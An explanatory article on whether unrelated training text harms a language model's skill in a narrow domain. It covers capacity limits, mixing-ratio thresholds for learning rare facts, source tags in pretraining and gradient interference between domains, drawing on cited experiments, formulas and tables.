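# How unrelated training text can interfere with a language model's skill in a familiar domain

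## What the hypothesis says and what would count as interference

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It gets its abilities from a very large collection of writing in many languages (encyclopedia articles, novels, program code, recipes, gossip, chess games), all of which shapes the same set of internal numbers. Learning one subject can therefore change how well the model does in another. Researchers call an improvement positive transfer and a decline negative transfer or interference.

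The target domain is the narrow subject in which a language model's performance is measured. The hypothesis is that training the model on unrelated text, which neither teaches nor contradicts the target domain, leaves it worse in that domain than it would have been without the text.

Gains and losses between distant subjects are easy to produce on a small scale. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, took Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta with about three billion internal numbers, and gave separate copies of it extra training on one narrow dataset each, 10,000 examples at a time. (They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original numbers and trains a small add-on.) Then they tested every copy on every task. Some of the scores, in per cent correct:

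| Extra training on | Maths word problems | Large-number arithmetic | Judging Flipkart shop reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 9.78 | 6.36 | 63.55 |
| Maths problems | 44.96 | 5.40 | 46.10 |
| Flipkart shop reviews | 14.59 | 5.96 | 92.65 |
| Amazon shop reviews | 12.97 | 9.15 | 39.95 |
| Film reviews | 12.78 | 6.96 | 85.55 |
| Sentence pairs (does one follow from the other?) | 9.33 | 6.00 | 5.85 |

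Training on maths took 17 points off the model's score for telling positive customer reviews from negative ones. Training on shop reviews, however, raised its score on word problems by almost 5 points and barely changed its score on large-number arithmetic, which fell by 0.4 points, or about eight answers in 2,000. Amazon reviews made the model worse at Flipkart reviews, while film reviews made it much better at them, so a person's sense of which texts are alike is a poor guide to which will interfere. The effect also depends on the model. In *Donors and Recipients* (2025), fine-tuning on a test of common misconceptions brought large gains on other tasks in one Gemma model, but small gains or occasional losses in the Qwen 2.5 family.

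### Why all subjects share one set of weights

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that scale the signals passing through the network. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures the model's error. For language models the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token contributes 0.69 to this average if *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 if *p* is 0.01. The gradient is the direction in the space of weights in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats the process with the next batch of text.

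Pretraining, the first and longest stage, does this on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, as in the review experiment. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), estimated that the 70-billion-weight version stores roughly 0.07 bits per token. Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called what the model retains "a hazy recollection" of the training documents.

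Nothing in this procedure sets weights aside for chess or for cookery. Write *w* for the weights and δ for the mixing ratio, the share of training tokens that comes from the target domain. Pretraining then reduces

*L*(*w*) = δ · *L*_target(*w*) + (1 − δ) · *L*_other(*w*)

and the same *w* stands in both terms. Suppose chess makes up one token in a thousand. A step that lowers the loss on everything else by 0.001 and raises the loss on chess by 0.5 still lowers the total, and so training counts it as progress.

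Networks partly separate different domains. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied six models whose design should favour separation, because a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. For each of several domains, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese text, they identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while two different domains shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Task format also mattered, since multiple-choice questions and free writing on the same kind of content shared only about 35%, averaged over several cut-offs. The overlap between domains makes both interference and positive transfer possible, so it doesn't show which will occur.

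### A skill can be lost, or present and not called up

A lower score can mean that the model has lost the skill, that it never learned it, or that it still has the skill but the question doesn't bring it out.

The 5.85% in the table is far below chance. Flipkart reviews have three labels, so random guessing would get about a third of them right. A score that low looks more like a way of answering carried over from another task than like forgetting. The skill is also not hard to bring out. When Krishna and colleagues put three solved examples in the prompt of an even smaller Llama, with one billion weights and no extra training, it classified 90.95% of the reviews correctly.

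Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a new network on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays, universities and employers, and taught it to answer questions about them. They then taught it about 20,000 more people. Within 150 steps of this new training, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained it for a single pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers weren't in the retraining data. Its accuracy returned to nearly 100%. Even at the end of the training on new people, the same retraining brought accuracy to 96%, so the facts were still stored in the network.

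Sometimes an old skill comes back without a reminder. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) saw recall of one group of old facts collapse, partly return while training continued on new facts alone, and then slowly decline. Access can also fail before storage does. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on an artificial grammar and fine-tuned them on sentences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but still used them correctly when they appeared in the preceding text. That ability, and the internal representations behind it, decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

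A single accuracy figure therefore can't show whether a model has lost an ability or still has it but isn't using it, and often no other evidence is available. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning cut scores for general abilities by 33.2 points on average. After one model was tuned on nutrition, its score for acknowledging that a query was not about food fell from 99.6% to 10.7%. That is a serious failure for users, but the two scores alone don't show whether the model had lost the older ability.

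### Which text the hypothesis is about

False text about the target domain is a different problem from unrelated text. A chess book with the wrong rule for the knight would obviously make a model worse at chess, but that would not be evidence that recipes do the same. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) reports an image experiment that separates the effect of wrong labels from that of strange inputs. A model learned to recognise office objects in photographs from a good camera, with the help of extra webcam photographs. When 90% of the extra photographs were distorted and 90% had random labels, adding them lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. When all of them were distorted but correctly labelled, adding them raised accuracy by 6.5 points. The net harm therefore came from the wrong labels. These were small image tasks, so for language models the result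 is only a reason to consider false text and unrelated text separately.

Whether a text counts as false also depends on the target domain, since a wrong star rating is false about product reviews but irrelevant to arithmetic. Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned one model on correctly labelled Amazon reviews and another on deliberately mislabelled ones. On maths word problems, the first scored 3.34% and the second 4.02%.

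Distracting text in the prompt also falls outside the hypothesis, because it doesn't change the model's weights. Training text does, and so affects every later question. One problem in the Bangla mathematics test *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) asks how many bolts of fibre a shirt needs, and the altered version adds a sentence about the price of a bolt and a discount. The added sentence may lead a model to a wrong answer, but the error goes away when the sentence is deleted.

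Text written by a related model can teach a model skills that no reader would find in the text. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) had a model with extra training choose between two ordinary words in prompts unrelated to the tasks they cared about. They then trained a second model, derived from the same original model, on those single-word choices. The second model improved in scientific knowledge, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. An experimenter who wants truly unrelated text therefore has to check where it came from as well as what it is about.

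### Worse than what?

"Worse than without the text" needs a baseline. The natural definition of transfer is performance in the target domain with the other text minus performance without it. Wang and colleagues gave the formal version in terms of error. With *A* for the learning method, *S* for the other data, *T* for the target data and *R* for the expected error in the target domain, the negative transfer gap is

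*R*(*A*(*S*, *T*)) − *R*(*A*(∅, *T*))

and negative transfer occurs when the gap is above zero. Both terms contain the same *A*, and that is deliberate. Someone who compared the mixed learner with the best imaginable target-only learner might blame the data for a weakness of the method. And if the definition allowed the best possible method on both sides, negative transfer could never occur, because one available method is to ignore *S*. Harm from unrelated text is therefore always a fact about a way of learning. For language models that means a network of a certain size, trained by gradient steps on next-token prediction.

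The gap also depends on how much labeled target data the learner has. In another image task, Wang and colleagues varied only the share of target pictures with labels, keeping the method and the level of damage to the extra pictures fixed. With no labels, the gap was −17.2 points, so even damaged pictures helped a lot. The gap rose to 1.2 points with 10% of the target pictures labeled, 8.9 with 30% and 18.8 with 50%. The extra pictures did more harm as labels increased because the learner could already do well without them.

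For language models there is a further choice, which an example with invented numbers makes plain:

| Model | Target tokens | Other tokens | Score in the target domain (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | none | 80% |
| B | 10 billion | 90 billion | 78% |
| C | 1 billion | 9 billion | 60% |

Comparing B with A is a same-target-data comparison. Both models train on the same amount of target text, but B also trains on other text, so its 2-point loss is interference. Comparing C with A is a same-compute comparison. Both train on 10 billion tokens in total, but C sees only a tenth as much target text because other text replaces the rest. C scores 20 points lower than A, and having less target text may explain most of that loss. A fourth model trained only on 1 billion target tokens would show how much. If it scored 61%, the reduction in target text would account for 19 of the 20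 points and interference for 1. The hypothesis concerns only the points lost to interference, although someone with a fixed compute budget may care about all 20.

*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) uses "interference" in yet another sense. The researchers compared 52 openly available models and estimated how fast each kind of pretraining text lowers the error on each test. They say a kind of text interferes when it lowers the error more slowly than the average rate would predict, so text that interferes in this sense can still improve a model's results. They found this most clearly for books and encyclopedia text on programming tests. Their estimates come mostly from models that other groups had built for other purposes, and they treat them as associations.

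Unrelated text may even protect a skill. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by a team at DatologyAI, describes models pretrained on 200 billion tokens of mostly general text, with a small set of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs mixed in and repeated. Fine-tuning on such a set alone led to overfitting, where a model memorises its examples and does worse on new ones. The loss on unseen domain text began to rise after about five passes. But a model that had already been through the music set 33 times, mixed with general text, overfitted less in fine-tuning than one trained on it for the first time. The team's explanation is that the surrounding text keeps the model from memorising. All of their models had general text in pretraining, so this is not a same-target-data comparison, but it gives good reason to expect that such a comparison could show a benefit from unrelated text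 when target text is scarce.

### Five ways the harm could arise

Five mechanisms could produce interference. They can act together, but they call for different remedies.

- Limited capacity: the weights can hold only so much information, and unrelated facts may take up room that a small domain needs.
- Conflicting updates: the step that lowers the loss on recipes may raise the loss on chess.
- Shared dimensions: a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap, and one concept can disturb the reading of another.
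- Wrong associations: familiar wording may call up an answer that belongs elsewhere, as when, by Karpathy's account to Patel, coding models kept pressing a standard component on a program that he had designed to do without it.
- Order of learning: later text may overwrite an earlier skill that no longer gets any practice, an effect on record since experiments with small networks in the 1980s.

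## Limited capacity: how other text crowds out a small domain

A network's capacity is the amount of information its weights can hold, measured in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers, so remembering which of 300 universities someone attended takes about 8.2 bits.

Much later work starts from Allen-Zhu and Li's (2024) estimate of model capacity in *Physics of Language Models*. They wrote short biographies of invented people, giving each person a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained models with OpenAI's early GPT-2 architecture only on these biographies. They chose the details at random, so no model could predict them from general knowledge. They could therefore use a model's loss on those details to calculate how many bits it must have stored. Each person's details contained about 47.6 bits of information, not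 counting the name.

When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million weights stored about 2 bits per weight (usually written "bits per parameter") at their best, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared only 100 times, this peak fell to about 1 bit per weight. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the combined content of English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

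The number of bits a model can store per weight depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 in small networks that memorised random labels. The evidence that a limit exists is stronger than the evidence for any particular value. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that the total a model memorised levelled off as its training set grew, so it memorised less about each example. It also found that with still more text, models retained fewer details of single examples and learned more patterns that hold across many. Both effects could weaken a model's skill in a small domain full of one-off details.

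### Junk that looks like knowledge

Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk data to the training set. One token in eight came from biographies of the people they wanted the model to know, and the other seven came from biographies of 100 million other invented people. They made training eight times longer, so each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Because the amount of useful data stayed the same, the resulting loss of knowledge is due to interference from the junk.

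Models trained with the junk stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without it. Repeating the useful facts more often recovered much of the loss. When each fact appeared 300, 600 and 1,000 times, the shortfall was 3-fold, 1.5-fold and 1.3-fold. But Allen-Zhu and Li compared all of these results with 100 appearances without junk, which understates the loss in the longer runs. Without junk, models store about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 appearances, compared with 1 after 100, so the loss at 1,000 appearances is roughly 2.6-fold when both models see each fact equally often.

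The junk slowed the models' learning, which is why repetition helped. It can't simply have used up the models' capacity. It covered 100 million people, so a run showed each of them far less than once on average (0.05 to 0.2 times in the examples Allen-Zhu and Li give), and Allen-Zhu and Li judged that the models learned almost nothing about them.

Junk text did no harm when the models could learn it. When seven-eighths of the tokens came from repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people, the models stored as much useful knowledge after 100 appearances of the useful text as they had without any junk. Storing the facts about 1,000 people takes only about 48,000 bits, and once a model has learned them, further repeats add little new information.

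The most effective remedy added no capacity either. Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token at the start of every useful biography. This cut the 20-fold loss at 100 appearances to 2-fold, and at 300 appearances the models matched the result for 100 appearances without junk. Marking the junk instead also worked. Useful and junk biographies used the same sentences, so without a mark nothing distinguished a name that would recur from one that wouldn't. Recipes and chess games are distinguishable without a mark, so the 20-fold loss is probably a poor guide to how recipes would affect chess skill. It applies better to a small set of reliable facts scattered among web pages with similar wording.

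### Source tags in ordinary pretraining

A web page's address can serve as a ready-made tag. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name (en.wikipedia.org, for instance) in front of every document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten general tests. Without tags, the same model averaged 55.7% after the same amount of training, and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Gao and colleagues ran each setup only once, and one point is a small gap. But tags helped at every size they tried, from 600 million to 8 billion weights, and on three collections of web text.

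They also tried scrambling the addresses into meaningless codes, and concluded that a tag works mainly by grouping documents from the same source. This fits the earlier result, where the special token had no meaning of its own.

Only some kinds of tag speed up training. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on text tagged with web addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as an untagged one did after 100 billion, while labels for quality, or for topic and format, made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) attributed this to how detailed the tags were, because a fine-grained quality score also sped up training and a coarse one did not. Using two helpful tags together brought no further gain.

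Training with tags hurts a model's performance when the user doesn't supply them. Gao and colleagues trained one model with tags throughout training and tested it without them. It scored 28.8% on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, while a model trained without tags scored 42.7%. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars to study this problem. Models trained with tags were worse at inferring the hidden source of a short prompt, because the tag had always identified it, and they caught up only on longer prompts.

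The tests on web text measured general ability. They make it plausible that tags protect small domains in real pretraining, but none of these studies compared skill in a small domain with and without the surrounding text, and with and without tags.

### A threshold for small domains

Ordinary web text can compete for a model's capacity because, unlike random junk, it contains information worth storing. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a very large collection of educational web pages. On these mixtures, they trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, an open series built for research. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted the answer as right only if it matched exactly.

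They trained a model with 70 million weights on 32 billion tokens, varying the share that came from 320,000 biographies. These are averages over three runs:

| Mixing ratio | Details recalled (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | 7.3 |
| 0.35 | 27.5 |
| 0.40 | 40.4 |
| 0.45 | 58.1 |

Guessing at random gets 0.44% right, so up to a mixing ratio of 0.25 the model learned almost nothing about these people, despite training on billions of tokens about them. In a model with 410 million weights trained on 1.28 million biographies, recall rose more steeply, from near zero at a ratio of 0.3 to 80% at 0.4. Gu and colleagues found the same jump when they held the mixing ratio fixed and varied the size of the model. Recall stayed near zero up to a certain size and then climbed quickly above 60%, and that size was smaller when the mixing ratio was higher. Recall also jumped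 as the mixing ratio rose in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights, although those runs were short (1 to 2 billion tokens) and used only 10,000 to 20,000 biographies.

These ratios are far higher than in real pretraining. Gu and colleagues point out that Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the tokens for OLMo 2, a family of open models. They also used far more biographies, for models of this size, than many narrow subjects have facts, so the threshold's position doesn't carry over directly.

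All of these comparisons use the same amount of compute, so a low score might mean only that the model had too little training on the biographies. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-weight model at a ratio of 0.2 for 512 billion tokens, sixteen times the usual length, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Recall was still near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which were trained only on biographies, reached their full capacity after each one had appeared 1,000 times.

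The required training time also grew very fast as the ratio fell. Gu and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the number of steps the model took to reach 40% recall at ratios of 0.3 and above. At a ratio of 0.25, the model took more than twice as many steps as the curve predicted.

Another set of runs, which they did to check their training settings, comes closer to isolating interference. They chose the training lengths so that every model went through the biographies the same number of times. The token counts below are calculated from the ratios and lengths they report.

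| Mixing ratio | Biography tokens | Web tokens | Details recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.8 billion | 3.2 billion | 87.1 |
| 0.4 | 12.8 billion | 19.2 billion | 39.7 |
| 0.2 | 12.8 billion | 51.2 billion | 0.5 |

Adding more web text while keeping the amount of target text the same reduced recall from 87% to chance. This is strong evidence for interference in a small model. The only missing comparison is a run with no web text, which would show whether the first few billion tokens of it helped or hurt recall.

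Much of what people want from a model in chess or mathematics is a procedure, whereas invented birthplaces can only be memorised. Gu and colleagues therefore tested a procedure, finding the slope of a line through two points. They took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of this calculation, and mixed the result into web text as before. Accuracy on new slope problems showed the same jumps with model size and with mixing ratio. A typical run at a ratio of 0.4 contained fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems, yet the model got 60% of randomly drawn problems right, so it was not just recalling answers it had seen.

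In another task, the model had to find the largest of 30 numbers between 0 and 99, which allows 10⁶⁰ different lists. The 70-million-weight model reached 60% after fewer than 3,500 distinct examples at a ratio of 0.5, and the jumps appeared again. So the threshold is not limited to arbitrary facts. But both procedures are very simple, and nobody has shown that skill at chess or proof-writing also appears suddenly.

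### Where the threshold comes from

The 70-million-weight model had room for the biographies. Each person's five details come to about 46 bits, so 320,000 people need about 15 million bits, and at 2 bits per weight the model could have held 140 million. Gu and colleagues explain its failure as a knapsack problem, in which a bag of limited size must be filled with the most valuable load. Training minimizes the total loss, so capacity goes wherever it lowers that total most. A small domain can therefore get no capacity even though all of it would fit.

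The threshold comes from comparing how much one more bit of capacity reduces the loss when used for the target data and when used for the other text. The comparison assumes a model with a capacity of *M* bits, trained at a mixing ratio δ, with loss measured in bits. Every fact has the same frequency *p* within the target data.

Suppose the model spends the bit on a fact. An unknown fact adds to the loss every time it comes up, and each bit stored about it removes one bit of that loss on each occasion. Since the fact comes up with frequency *p*, the loss on the target data falls by *p*. Target data make up a share δ of the whole, so the total loss falls by

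δ · *p*

Now suppose the bit goes to web text. Language models improve with size along a curve that flattens out, and the lowest loss on web text that *M* bits can buy is roughly

*C* + *A* · *M*^(−α)

where *C*, *A* and α are constants. The slope of this curve gives the value of one more bit, α · *A* · *M*^(−α−1). Web text makes up a share 1 − δ of the whole, so the total loss falls by

(1 − δ) · α · *A* · *M*^(−(α+1))

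As long as the second quantity is larger than the first, an ideal learner gives every bit to web text and none to the facts. The balance tips where the two are equal:

δ / (1 − δ) = α · *A* / (*p* · *M*^(α+1))

When δ is small, 1 − δ is close to 1, and the critical ratio is proportional to

1 / (*p* · *M*^(α+1))

The formula also explains why the jump is sudden. All the biographies are equally common, so a bit used on any of them is worth the same. Once another bit used on web text would be worth less than that, every further bit goes to biographies until the model has stored them all. The length of training doesn't appear in the formula, because repeating the same mixture changes neither δ nor *p*. On this account, 3,000 appearances at a ratio of 0.2 fail for the same reason as 200.

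Gu and colleagues measured α at about 0.283 on FineWeb-Edu. At that value, doubling a model's capacity divides the critical ratio by 2^1.283, or about 2.4. If a domain had to make up 1% of the training tokens for one model to start learning it, the threshold would be about 0.41% for a model twice as large and about 0.05% for one ten times as large. A small model can therefore learn nothing from a domain at a ratio that works for a large model, and a dataset may look useless in a trial run on a small model even though a larger one would learn it well.

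To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues gave 10,000 biographies different frequencies, set the mixing ratio at 0.01, and looked for the frequency below which models of each size stopped learning them. The theory predicts that this threshold falls as model size *M* to the power −1.283. They observed −1.152, which is good agreement for such a simple theory. At the observed exponent, doubling the model's size would divide the threshold by about 2.2 instead of 2.4. They also did a rougher check on finished models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using the page views of Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for how often facts appear in training text. Larger models in each family could answer questions about less popular subjects, again roughly following a power law.

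### Learning more facts by throwing some away

If the critical ratio depends on *p*, a small domain can pass the threshold without getting more tokens. In a dataset of *S* equally common facts, *p* is proportional to 1/*S*. Discarding half of the facts and filling the same number of tokens with the rest makes each remaining fact appear twice as often, which halves the critical ratio.

Gu and colleagues tried this with 410 million weights, 1.28 million biographies, a mixing ratio of 0.2 and 32 billion tokens in total. The scores count all 1.28 million people, including those they had left out:

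| Biographies kept | Details recalled, out of all 1.28 million people (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 (all) | 0.4 |
| 800,000 (62.5%) | 1.2 |
| 720,000 (56.25%) | 39.8 |
| 640,000 (50%) | 37.5 |
| 320,000 (25%) | 23.5 |

When trained on the full dataset, the model did no better than guessing. When trained on 720,000 people, it recalled the equivalent of about 510,000 complete biographies. With 320,000 people, it learned nearly all the details, but there were fewer to learn. With 800,000, each person again appeared too rarely in the training data.

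These results also let us check the theory. According to the balance equation, the jump between 720,000 and 800,000 people at a ratio of 0.2 implies that the full set should need a ratio of about 0.29 to 0.31. In the earlier runs with the full set, the model recalled almost nothing at 0.3 and 80% at 0.4, so the prediction is about right, though perhaps slightly low.

The obvious alternative is to raise the mixing ratio, but this lowers the model's general performance. At a ratio of 0.3, the model still recalled none of the full set of biographies, and its average on five general tests fell to 55.3%, from 57.4% with no biographies. With biographies of 720,000 people at a ratio of 0.2, the average was 56.3%.

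Discarding facts also worked when Gu and colleagues continued the training of existing Pythia models. In a model with 1 billion weights, recall on 2.56 million invented people rose from 0.4% to 32.9% when they kept only half of the people. They then used Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 real people, each with ten paraphrases, and tested whether a model with 410 million weights could give the year and month of birth. At a mixing ratio of 0.1, dropping half the people quadrupled the number of correct answers.

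Someone who needs all the facts can shorten each one instead. Gu and colleagues condensed the Wikipedia biographies into lines with only the name, birth date and occupation, and added these to the full versions while keeping the mixing ratio at 0.1. When the short lines amounted to 10% of the original tokens, each fact appeared roughly twice as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. A threshold explains why a threefold increase in frequency had a much larger effect than it normally would.

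Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Cram Less to Fit More*. In their analysis, a model's accuracy on facts falls below what its capacity would allow whenever the training data contain more information than the model can hold. Talwar adds, in an account of a talk on the work, that the shortfall is worse when some facts are much more common than others. Their remedy is to use the training loss to choose which facts to keep, leaving fewer facts with more even frequencies.

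### How far the capacity argument reaches

Most of this evidence concerns memorised facts in models with fewer than 500 million weights. Gu and colleagues had too little computing time to repeat most of their runs, though the three-run averages for the smallest mixture study varied little. Their theory also describes an ideal learner that reaches the lowest total loss its capacity permits, and real training may stop well short of that. The theory assumes that the two kinds of text share no information, but real subjects overlap.

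In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) relax the assumption about overlap. In their model, domains share their most common skills, such as grammar and basic logic, and differ in their rare ones. Only the rare skills compete for capacity, since a shared skill takes up room once and serves every domain. With this assumption, they predicted the losses of models trained on different mixtures more accurately than earlier formulas did, and with fewer adjustable constants. Constants fitted on small models could also be used to choose good mixtures for larger ones. These results support the idea that domains compete for capacity but don't prove it, because a formula can fit the losses well for other reasons. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), theory in this area still rests on restrictive assumptions and coarse curve fitting,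 and gives little exact guidance on how to divide a training budget.

The argument implies that harm to a subject like chess should be uneven. The way a knight moves matters in almost every game, so the few bits that store it improve many predictions. An obscure line in a rare opening needs bits of its own but seldom improves a prediction, so web text should crowd it out long before the knight's move. A natural subject mixes common and rare knowledge, and Gu and colleagues note that its items would cross their thresholds one at a time. The average score would then rise smoothly, and a researcher who looked only at the average could miss that some items were not being learned at all.

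A sudden jump in a same-compute comparison suggests that too little training on the domain isn't the only cause of low scores, but it doesn't show how much the unrelated text itself lowers them. The runs with equal biography tokens and the junk experiment with equal appearances are better evidence of that effect, and both showed large losses. But both used small models. The threshold should fall as models grow, and some larger models do tolerate a lot of junk.

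Evidence also suggests that limited storage space is only part of the explanation. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) pretrained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks. One task was comparing tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. When examples were rare, only the larger models learned the tasks, and they could solve cases they had never seen. This agrees with the knapsack account. Huang and colleagues also varied the spacing of the examples while keeping their total number the same. In some runs the comparison task appeared once in every batch, and in others a hundred examples arrived together every hundred batches. The wider the gaps, the worse the model did on the task. Limited room alone doesn't explain this,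 because each example is worth just as much to an ideal learner at any spacing. The gaps matter because the model trains on other text in between, and those updates can undo what the last examples taught.

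## Conflicting updates during training

An update on one text can reinforce or undo what a model has learned from another, depending mainly on whether the gradients of the two texts point in similar or opposing directions.

### How a step on one text changes the loss on another

Write *g*_A and *g*_B for the gradients of the loss on two texts, A and B. A training step of size η on text B moves the weights from *w* to *w* − η · *g*_B. If the step is small, the loss on A becomes approximately

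*L*_A(*w*) − η · (*g*_A · *g*_B)

The term in brackets is a dot product, the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. Training on B also lowers the loss on A when the dot product is positive, and makes the model worse at A when it is negative.

In a model with only two weights, the gradients might be (3, 1) for A and (−2, 1) for B. Their dot product is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, so a step of 0.1 on B raises the loss on A by −0.1 × (−5) = 0.5. A step of 0.1 on A would lower the loss on A by 0.1 × (9 + 1) = 1, so each step on B undoes half of a step on A.

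Researchers usually divide the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients. The result, the cosine similarity, is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the example it is −0.71.

The approximation works well for real models. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, checked it on GPT-2 and found a typical error below 10% for a single step. (Most language models train with Adam, a method that rescales the step for each weight, so the raw gradients describe their updates less exactly.) Adding the next term of the expansion brought the error below 4%:

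½ · η² · *g*_Bᵀ *H*_A *g*_B

Here *H*_A describes how the loss on A curves around the current weights. This term matters most for a skill that the model has already learned. In that case *g*_A is close to zero, so the dot product is too, whatever B is about. But the weights are near a minimum of the loss on A, so moving them in almost any direction raises that loss, and the increase grows with the square of the distance. If one step raises the loss on A by 0.00001, a hundred steps in the same direction raise it by 0.1, which is ten thousand times as much. While training still includes examples of A, their gradient grows as the weights move away from the minimum and pulls them back. Without those examples, nothing pulls the weights back, which is one reason why training on one domain after another can do so much damage.

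### Why unrelated texts should barely disturb each other

Two random directions in a space with very many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, whereas two arrows drawn at random on a sheet of paper often point in similar or opposite directions. The dot product adds one term per dimension, and with many dimensions the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. In *d* dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√*d* in size. That is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.00003 in a billion, the number of dimensions for a model with a billion weights.

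If recipe gradients pointed in random directions relative to chess gradients, a training step on a recipe would change the chess loss by about 0.003% as much as an equally long step on chess, and would lower it as often as raise it. Most of these changes would therefore cancel out, so a million recipe steps would together change the chess loss by about 3% as much as one chess step.

This is a serious argument against the simple form of the hypothesis, in which any unrelated text does harm because it passes through the same weights. But it ignores the curvature term, and real gradients aren't random. A recipe and a chess commentary in English share words, grammar and punctuation, so a training step on either one changes the weights that handle these shared features. The shared features make the cosine positive where both texts continue the same way, but it can be negative where they continue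 differently. How often that happens has to be measured.

### Measured similarities between domains

*PiKE* (Li, Deng et al., 2025) tracked the gradients of different domains during pretraining. A model with 750 million weights was trained on six sources of English text: filtered web pages, Wikipedia, conversations, forums, books and news. The cosines between the sources' gradients started high and fell as training went on, but stayed mostly positive. In a second model, with a billion weights and six languages, the cosines seldom dropped below −0.1. Conflict was therefore rare, and weak where it occurred. However, some agreement was to be expected because all six English sources are general prose, and chess notation or formal proofs would have been a harder test.

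Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared tasks that have much less in common. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, they took questions from five tests (trivia, reading comprehension, school science, maths word problems and the behaviour of short programs) and rewrote each set so that the answer had to come in one of seven formats, such as true or false, a letter from A to D, or a structured record. This let them vary subject and format separately. Gradients from single examples are noisy, which pushes the measured cosine between them towards zero, so they corrected for this by dividing the cosine by how well the examples within each set agreed.

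The gradients of two question sets had a cosine of about 0.4 when the sets covered different subjects but shared a type of answer, and about zero when they had the same questions but different types of answer. For the 280 pairs of sets that shared neither subject nor type of answer, the average was −0.001 and the highest value 0.03. Kim and colleagues found this ordering in models with 1 to 13 billion weights, and at every stage from early pretraining onwards. This is expected from the geometric argument, in which texts with nothing in common hardly affect each other and a shared format is enough for one to affect another. However, they calculated the gradients only for the answers, which are often a single word. In pretraining every token contributes to the gradient, and subject matter may have more influence there.

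Format also affects scores. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) fine-tuned models on 4,800 multiple-choice questions about passages in Arabic dialects. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B then improved from 41% to 85% on similar questions in Hebrew, which is related to Arabic, but it also improved from 58% to 91% in French and from 56% to 88% in Korean. Models that could already handle this kind of question gained little in any language. The training had mostly taught the models how to answer such questions, which helped regardless of the language.

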